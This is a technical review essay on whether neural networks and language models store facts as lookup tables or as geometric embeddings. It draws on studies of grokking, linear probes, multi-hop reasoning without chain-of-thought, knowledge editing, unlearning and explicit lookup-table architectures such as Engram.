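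Training settles on one of these equivalent versions, and the update rules for TinyNN suggest which one. With plain gradient descent in very small steps, ΦᵀΦ and **WW**ᵀ + **W**ᵀ**W** change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If all the weights start near zero and **W** is symmetric, ΦᵀΦ therefore ends up close to 2**W**². **W** then has the same directions as the embeddings, and the off-diagonal part disappears unless some patterns are equally long. A pattern that contributes λ to the scores gets a squared length proportional to |λ|^(2/3), so stronger patterns, including zigzags, are longer.

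If the embeddings start large, their starting values dominate the difference and their lengths stay nearly equal, as in a table. This matches the effect of starting scale in the TinyNN runs, but it is only a rough guide because those runs used AdamW, which does not keep the difference constant.

A deep network has no single **W** to divide, because its nonlinear layers apply a different effective matrix to each input and its residual connections carry the original embedding past those layers.

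One can still test what a layer does, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for facts with named relations. In networks with enough capacity and trainable embeddings, a linear map for each relation recovered the answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. When the embeddings were frozen, this method did no better than chance.

They then altered the information about one relation inside the network. When the question was about that relation, the feed-forward layer's answer changed to match, while answers about other relations stayed the same. A table of memorised subject–answer pairs should not follow such changes reliably, so the layer seems to select the relevant part of whatever vector it receives. This is good evidence about where these networks store facts, but the facts were random, so it does not show that embeddings reflect distances in a graph.

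### Whether the table comes first

The view of Noroozizadeh and colleagues that a table comes first and a geometry later rests partly on two studies of grokking.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 of 200 possible relations, and each relation led to a random entity. The network also trained on about 274,000 two-step questions, such as where someone's wife was born. These questions used only 95% of the facts, and the network saw the other 5% only as individual facts.

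After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of the training examples right, but at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the 95% of facts. Its accuracy on those questions became nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on questions that combined two facts from the remaining 5% was still zero after two million steps.

To see what had changed, the researchers used the logit lens, which compares an internal vector with the output table to find the token it most resembles. They also swapped internal vectors between questions to see which ones affected the answer. The intermediate entity (the wife, in the example) was already visible in the middle layers when grokking began. During grokking, its influence on the answer grew as the upper layers learned the second step.

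They attribute the change to efficiency. Memorising every answer directly takes about 314,000 entries, one for each fact and each training question. Looking up one fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers takes at most 80,000, even though many facts must be stored twice. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts.

The final mechanism is two lookups in a row, which makes it odd evidence for geometric storage. It also explains why the network failed on the last 5% of facts. Training never used them for a second step, so the upper layers had no copy of them. When the first four layers shared their weights with the last four, the network slowly learned to answer these questions too. The network also had little structure to map, because the facts were random and nearly every entity could reach nearly every other within three hops.

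Another experiment in the same study comes closer to geometric storage. Entities had values from 1 to 20 on attributes such as age, and the network learned to compare them. The researchers withheld some of the values and gave the network only a sample of the comparisons involving them. After long training, the network compared pairs of withheld values with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and could state most of the values correctly. It had therefore combined many separate comparisons into a position for each entity. The researchers did not measure whether nearby values also had similar embeddings.

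Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), who found the clusters of vectors for intermediate entities, used almost the same data and network. They could read the intermediate entity from the fifth layer in 92.1% of cases while the network was only memorising, and in 98.8% once it could answer new questions. But the network could not use this information until much later. When they moved the vector into another question during the memorising phase, the network almost never gave the answer that followed from that entity.

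In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the clusters became tight early while accuracy improved more gradually, so Ye and colleagues consider clustering necessary but not sufficient. The clusters are also consistent with storage in a table. A network that does two table lookups in a row needs them too, because the second lookup only works if the first always returns the same key.

Both studies show that a more reusable mechanism can replace direct memorisation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret this change as a move from associative to geometric storage, but the measurements don't test this interpretation.

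### Whether larger networks rely more on a table

A larger network has more room for a table, so it might reason worse. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained language models of different sizes on single facts from a real knowledge graph with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 facts. They then tested whether the models could infer missing facts from known ones, with ten options per question. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather.

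Larger models always fitted the training facts better. But with long training, test loss fell and then rose again as model size increased. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the larger models relied too much on associative storage.

The revised 2026 version of the study weakens that case. It compares the models' best results during training, and larger models can match the best smaller one. They do worse only if training continues for too long. If a growing table caused that decline, it would be displacing the geometry late in training, the opposite of the order Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose. The study did not examine the embeddings, so the cause could also be ordinary overfitting, unrelated to either kind of storage.

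Size had no such effect in the grokking experiments. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer training steps to learn two-step questions but otherwise behaved the same. Their training data included many examples of the reasoning they tested, which may have made direct memorisation less likely at every size.

Widening the embeddings is a more direct way to make room for a table. Jiang and colleagues attributed structured embeddings to a shortage of dimensions, but the wide TinyNN formed a geometry without such a shortage. The falling scores on Reddy and colleagues' 3-regular graphs suggest that extra width could still shift storage towards a table.

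A network's size may also affect how quickly it memorises, but the evidence conflicts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found that larger transformers needed fewer repetitions to memorise random binary sequences. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models could be slower than smaller ones when the data had weak patterns or none. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the faster memorisation in their study to practice, because a network that has memorised many random sequences learns new ones faster. Differences in practice might therefore explain the conflict.

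Panwar and colleagues also found that networks memorise different parts of a mixed dataset in separate bursts, in a consistent order. Something similar might happen when networks learn graphs. In a small-world graph, most edges follow the ring and a few are random shortcuts. A network could plausibly store the regular edges in a map and the shortcuts in a table, perhaps at different times, and a single score for the whole graph would not reveal this.

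### How to measure the shares

For a network with one middle matrix, the most useful measurement would count edges. The geometric margin depends on the worst node, so it turns negative if the geometry fails for just one node out of thousands. One could instead test each edge twice, once with only the diagonal part of the matrix and once after removing the graph's slow patterns from the embeddings:

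| Retrieved with the diagonal part only | Retrieved without the slow patterns | Most likely storage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Map |
| No | Yes | Table |
| Yes | Yes | Both, or zigzags and other fast patterns |
| No | No | Map and table together |

The first test should use the diagonal that retrieves the most edges, not the one that remains after training. Networks with frozen random codes of the same width would show how many edges the tests assign to a map by chance. Rescaling can make a table look like a map, so the counts describe the network only as trained. For the same reason, comparisons between networks should use the same optimiser and starting scale.

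These counts cover only edges, so a full account also needs a test on distant nodes. One could fit a probe to the positions of some nodes and test it on the rest, before and after removing the slow patterns. In the eight-number example, this test would show that the circle holds the information about distance, even though the table can retrieve every edge without the circle.

Repeating both measurements at checkpoints during a single training run would show whether individual edges move from the table to the map. In a deep network, one can still remove the slow patterns at each layer and count the lost edges, but there is no agreed equivalent of keeping only the diagonal. The best available substitute is to change a node's vector, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, and check whether the later layers' computations change to match.

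## From graph edges to facts in language models

So far, every edge in a graph has represented the same relation, but facts in text involve different named relations. A person has a birthplace, an employer and a native language, so a network must combine the person's name with the relation in the question. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how trained embeddings can store such facts, tested whether training produces this arrangement, and looked for signs of it in pretrained language models.

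### One embedding for all of a subject's answers

In this construction, every possible answer has a code made of +1s and −1s. A subject's embedding has one block per relation, containing the code for the subject's answer to that relation, followed by a final entry of 0. A relation's embedding is zero everywhere except in the final entry, which contains the relation's number.

An attention layer adds the embeddings of the subject and the relation. A small feed-forward network then keeps the block the question asks about and erases the others. If the question is about relation *j*, each entry *v* in block *i* becomes

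[*v* − 2|*j* − *i*|]₊ − [−*v* − 2|*j* − *i*|]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If *i* equals *j*, the result is *v*. Otherwise both brackets contain negative numbers and the result is zero. The network adds up the blocks and outputs the answer whose code has the largest dot product with the total.

For example, suppose each of four people was born in one of four cities and works in one of them. The cities' codes are (1, 1) for Rome, (1, −1) for Oslo, (−1, 1) for Lima and (−1, −1) for Cairo. Ada was born in Rome and works in Lima, and the question is where she works.

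| | Birthplace block | Workplace block | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| "Works in" (relation 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| After the feed-forward network | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | |

Adding the two blocks gives (−1, 1). The dot product of this sum is 2 with Lima's code, 0 with Rome's and Cairo's, and −2 with Oslo's, so the network outputs Lima. If Ada moves to Oslo, only the two numbers in her workplace block need to change. The feed-forward network stores no information about Ada or any other subject.

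With more subjects, the codes have to be longer. Ravfogel and colleagues use codes of length 6 log *N* for *N* subjects, with logarithms to base 2. A code's dot product with itself is then 6 log *N*, and they prove that one can choose the codes so that no two different ones have a dot product above 4.5 log *N*. The right answer therefore always wins. With *R* relations and the extra number, the embedding width is

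*d* = 6*R* log *N* + 1.

For 4,096 subjects and two relations, this is 145, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 12. The feed-forward network's width also grows with *R* log *N*. Attention can do the selecting instead, with one head per relation and slightly wider embeddings.

The embeddings store the facts here, as geometric storage requires, but random facts have no large-scale structure for the embeddings to reflect. In real data, two people with the same birthplace would have the same birthplace block, which would bring their embeddings closer even if no training example mentioned both. The embeddings would then contain some information about pairs never seen together, but much less than a map of distances would.

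### Questions that need several facts

Answering "Who is the mother of Ada's wife?" requires two hops, each using a different relation. Ravfogel and colleagues compare three ways for a network to answer *k*-hop questions. One uses chain-of-thought, in which the network writes out each intermediate answer in turn.

| Method | Layers | Embedding width grows with | Feed-forward width grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
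| Look up each hop in a table | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *NR* |
| Store all answers *k* hops away in the embedding | *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* + *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

Storing distant answers in the embedding quickly becomes impractical. With 2,048 subjects and 16 relations, a subject's 16 direct answers take 176 bits to store, while its 65,536 answers four hops away take about 721,000. Chain-of-thought avoids storing distant answers because each answer the network generates becomes a new input token, whose embedding contains the answers for the next hop.

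In their multi-hop experiments, a one-layer network with trainable embeddings and chain-of-thought had almost perfect accuracy in every setting, including four hops and 16 relations. Without chain-of-thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew.

These failures don't prove that the embeddings were too narrow, because the constructions without chain-of-thought need *k* layers and the trained network had only one. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of weights a network needs without chain-of-thought. But the bound is zero or negative in every multi-hop setting they tested, even assuming that each number in an embedding stores only one bit, so it doesn't rule out success there. The results are therefore better evidence that chain-of-thought helps than that the tasks are impossible without it.

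### Whether training finds this arrangement

Training starts from random embeddings, and nothing in it favours neat blocks. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore tested networks that had memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects, looking for the same arrangement in any mixture of directions.

The linear maps from the previous section, one for each relation, recovered answers from trainable embeddings almost perfectly, even for subjects left out of the fit. This result is hard to explain as a flexible probe fitting noise, because each answer belongs to only one subject per relation, so the correct answers for the left-out subjects never appeared in the fit. The maps could succeed only if the network encoded every subject's answer in a consistent way.

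The answer swaps, also described there, showed that the network uses this information. For each swap, the researchers computed the smallest change to an internal vector that would replace one answer with another. They tried each change with different numbers of directions and reported the best score, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

The third test is the most convincing. The researchers drew new random facts for the same subjects, froze the feed-forward network, and used the linear maps to calculate subject embeddings that would encode the new answers. Without retraining, the network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. A feed-forward network that had memorised the old facts should have performed at chance, and networks trained with frozen embeddings did perform near chance.

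### Errors when the embeddings are too narrow

If the embeddings have too few dimensions, the blocks must overlap. A network should then tend to confuse a subject's answers with one another, for example by giving a birthplace when asked for a workplace. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, comparing networks that recalled similar shares of the facts.

| Embeddings and width | Facts recalled | Errors that answer the wrong relation | Errors that answer for a similar subject | Median rank of the right answer when the network is wrong |
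|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable, 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 36 |
| Frozen, 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 124 |
| Trainable, 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 3 |
| Frozen, 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | About 2,048 |

At a width of 48, the trainable network assigned 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the answers for the same subject's other relations. It identified the right subject but could not distinguish between the relations.

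The frozen network's 39% is still about 100 times the chance rate. A large share of wrong-relation errors is therefore not enough to identify geometric storage without a frozen network for comparison, and a pretrained language model doesn't have one.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that these errors resemble hallucinations in language models, such as naming the wrong country's capital. But naming the wrong capital means giving the right relation for the wrong subject, and their networks rarely made that kind of error. Their relations also share a single pool of answers, whereas in ordinary text a language model can often rule out an answer to the wrong relation because it is the wrong kind of thing, such as an occupation instead of a city.

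### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly encoded answers in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their subjects were 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, covering 42 relations. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the output vector for the first token of the answer from the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject's name. They tested each probe on subjects it had not trained on.

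They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the right answer's position in the probe's ranking. The score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score across the models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. Guessing at random from the vocabulary would score close to zero.

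The result also held on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to facts in a public database. On facts that three of the models could already recall, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53% to 55% of cases. Always giving the most common answer would be right in 14% to 18% of cases.

These results are correlational. The probes show that the answers are available in the models' internal vectors, but the researchers did not change those vectors to see whether the models' answers changed. A probe can also rely on regularities among real facts. A person's name is a clue to their language and country, and one fact about a person often helps predict another. On T-REx, the probes for the two Llama models scored about 85% for languages spoken but only 30% to 35% for place of birth, which is harder to guess.

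For people, the score rose from 0.44 in the token embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. In most models the best layer was well past the middle, so earlier layers may have retrieved the answers from a table and added them to the subject's vector.

### Key-value memories and selectors

The older account of factual recall predicts such a process. Geva and colleagues interpreted feed-forward layers as key-value memories. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal interventions to identify the middle feed-forward layers as the main store of facts about a subject. Both accounts place the facts in the feed-forward layers, whereas in Ravfogel's construction these layers only select from information stored in the embeddings.

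A deep network could do both. Its earlier feed-forward layers could look up a subject's attributes and add them to the subject's vector, and later layers could select the one needed to answer the question. The linear probes would also succeed then, so their success in pretrained models doesn't show whether the facts were originally stored in a table or a geometry.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a small, one-layer transformer language model on about 184,000 sentences stating the same kinds of facts, and it recalled 99.4% of the answers they sampled. Probes ranked the right answer first 71% of the time when applied to the model's embeddings, and 52% of the time when applied after the transformer layer. So training on ordinary sentences can put facts into the embeddings, at least in a one-layer model. In the large models, probe scores rose through the middle layers instead.

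### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed that a network can find distant nodes in a path-star graph in a single step. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is combining two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. This is hard to test because a model may have seen the subject and the final answer together in training, which would let it answer without combining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions for which this was likely. The best models still combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

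Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested them on unusual combinations of facts, such as the winner of a Nobel Prize in a year calculated from an element's atomic number.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Without it, they scored 17% and 46% on two-hop questions. The filler contains no facts, so it seems to let the models compute more, much as pause tokens do in the path-star task.

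Subramani (September 2026) found in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* that GPT-6 Astra could often handle four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that person's surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time when the question named the city, Belgrade. It was right 70% of the time when it had to identify the city from its position on the Danube, and 20% when it first had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored 30%, 0% and 0% on the same three versions. The test was informal and used only 24 prompts, but the difference between the models is large.

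Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. If looping is the reason, better two-hop answers could come from repeated lookups and would not imply a better geometry.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examines how models solve two-step tasks, such as naming a word's opposite in Spanish or the birth year of a film's director. On some tasks, the intermediate answer appeared in the middle layers before the final one. On others, the model answered correctly with no detectable trace of the intermediate answer.

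The embeddings helped predict how strong the trace of the intermediate answer would be. For each task, the researchers tested how well a single fixed offset led from the input's embedding to the answer's output vector. The better the offset fitted, the weaker the trace. The offset's fit accounted for 65% of the variation in trace strength across 12 tasks in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and results were similar in other models.

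This is the most direct sign that geometry can replace a chain of lookups in a pretrained model, but it's a correlation over a few tasks. Finding the director's birth year was one of the tasks with no trace. Birth years may have similar output vectors, in which case one offset could fit them all fairly well without identifying the right year.

### Why a stored fact may not combine with others

Experiments with small models show that a model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. When pretraining included two-step facts about some of them, the models answered up to 76% of new two-step questions about those people. For people who had appeared only in single facts, the models recalled up to 97% of those facts but answered no more than 2% of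 two-step questions. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trace failures on two-step questions to the upper layers, as Wang, Yue and colleagues did in their grokking experiments. On single-fact questions, these layers mostly pass on an answer that the lower layers have already found, so they never learn to retrieve a second fact. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal vectors as inputs, the network answered many more two-step questions, even though it had been given no new two-step examples.

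Another solution is to return the intermediate entity to the embedding table, which a model using chain-of-thought does by writing the entity down. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built looped networks that do this internally. When they trained the networks only on the final answers, two of the three versions were almost perfect, even when the intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step example. When they trained the networks to predict every token, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then declined. The networks still recalled both facts, so forgetting does not explain the decline.

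Language models often fail to use facts they learned in fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models correctly answered 51% to 55% of two-step questions from their original knowledge, but only about 30% after fine-tuning changed the first fact, such as a person's citizenship.

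Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to output the new country but leaves the old one in the internal vector that the second step uses. After fine-tuning, that vector in one model was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Replacing it with the model's normal vector for the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. With an extra training term that moved the vector towards the new entity, the three models answered 62–71% of the questions correctly, more than they had from their original knowledge.

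Invented facts added by fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to how a language model stores what it learned in pretraining. A model may fail a two-step question only because the new fact is stored in the wrong place.

Part of the difficulty is unrelated to storage. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the facts in the prompt, giving three people's birth years and stating that other people were born in the same year as one of them. Models with 8 billion parameters, including transformers and Mamba2 models, did not reliably beat guessing. However, when the prompt contained no other text, the transformers reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

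### Editing one fact can damage others

Editing methods change a model's weights to replace one fact with another. If the model stores facts in a shared geometry, an edit that moves one entity could disturb its neighbours. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested this with a two-layer transformer trained on walks among 2,048 entities. The entities formed three separate rings, each with its own order, and the relations linked each entity to those one to four places away in either direction.

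The network learned the rings well, and its internal vectors reflected their shape. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Distance from the old answer to the new one | Fall in recall of trained facts | Distortion of internal distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | About 2 points | 1.8 |
| 2 places | About 67 points | 21–22 |
| 3 places | About 75–77 points | 25–27 |
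| 4 places | About 75 points | 27–29 |

The distortion score compares the distances between entities before and after the edit, and a score of zero means no change. The edit also damaged the other two rings, whose facts it was not supposed to affect. Even edits that corrected the network's mistakes reduced recall by about 22 points on average.

Nishi and colleagues also edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. Larger changes distorted the model's ring of months more and lowered its score on a general reasoning test. They report similar results for a Mamba model.

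There is good evidence that editing can damage other facts, and that the damage grows with the distance between the old answer and the new one. It is less certain that the distorted geometry causes the loss of accuracy, because a more distant answer may also require larger weight changes, which could do more damage in any network. Comparing these edits with random weight changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

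Fine-tuning can do similar damage in pretrained models. In Shi's experiments, models that had learned a new fact through fine-tuning still gave the right answer for only 26% to 42% of facts with the same relation but other subjects, compared with 65% to 83% of unrelated facts. The original models had answered all of these correctly. Shared geometry could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models learned to give the new answer to every question about that relation.

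Editing a geometrically stored fact doesn't necessarily damage others. Ravfogel's answer swaps left other relations intact, but those facts were random, so none depended on any other. An isolated change is much harder in a ring, where each entity's position has to agree with its neighbours' positions.

### Unlearning and false associations

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage could also limit unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model. This is a conjecture, but the six-node ring shows why it is plausible. In a lookup table, subtracting the two outer products for the edge between A and B removes that edge and changes nothing else. On the circle, A and B would still be 60 degrees apart without that edge, because the other five edges imply the same arrangement. Reducing their score from 0.5 to 0 means moving B until it is 90 degrees from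 A. B is then only 30 degrees from C, which raises that pair's score from 0.5 to 0.87.

Unlearning may be easier for a fact that nothing else implies, such as a random birthplace. In Ravfogel's construction, one could remove such a fact by blanking a single block of the subject's embedding. To test whether unlearning is easier in general for such facts, one could train one network on regular facts and another on random ones, remove the same number from each, and count how many other facts each network lost.

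Noroozizadeh and colleagues also suggest that geometric storage may produce false associations, because entities that are close together get high scores even when no fact connects them. The same property could help a model discover real connections that appear in no training document. The errors in narrow networks show that stored facts can interfere with one another, but not how often this interference causes large language models to make false statements.

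### Models with explicit lookup tables

Some recent language models include a separate lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, called Engram. A hash function turns the last few tokens of the text into a row number, and Engram retrieves the vector stored at that row of a large table. Different phrases can map to the same row, so Engram uses several hash functions with separate tables and joins the results. The model's current internal vector then controls how much of the retrieved information the model uses.

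According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), DeepSeek proposed Engram to reduce the computation models spend on simple recall. Engram's learned lookup tables feed into a few layers, such as layers 2 and 15 of 36. Since the row numbers depend only on the tokens, the system can fetch the vectors in advance and keep most of the table in cheaper memory. *NGM* (2026) lists other models with learned lookup tables, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

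Ravfogel and colleagues cite Engram because their construction has a similar advantage. It needs about as many parameters in total as a conventional table, but most are in embeddings, and a model reads only a few embedding rows at a time.

An explicit table doesn't guarantee associative storage in the sense used for graphs. The row numbers are arbitrary, but training determines the vectors in the rows, and those vectors could reflect relations between phrases that never appeared together. An ordinary embedding table also has arbitrary token numbers and trained vectors. To find out which kind of storage Engram uses, one would have to measure the trained rows and check whether the layers that read them select information from them or look up more.
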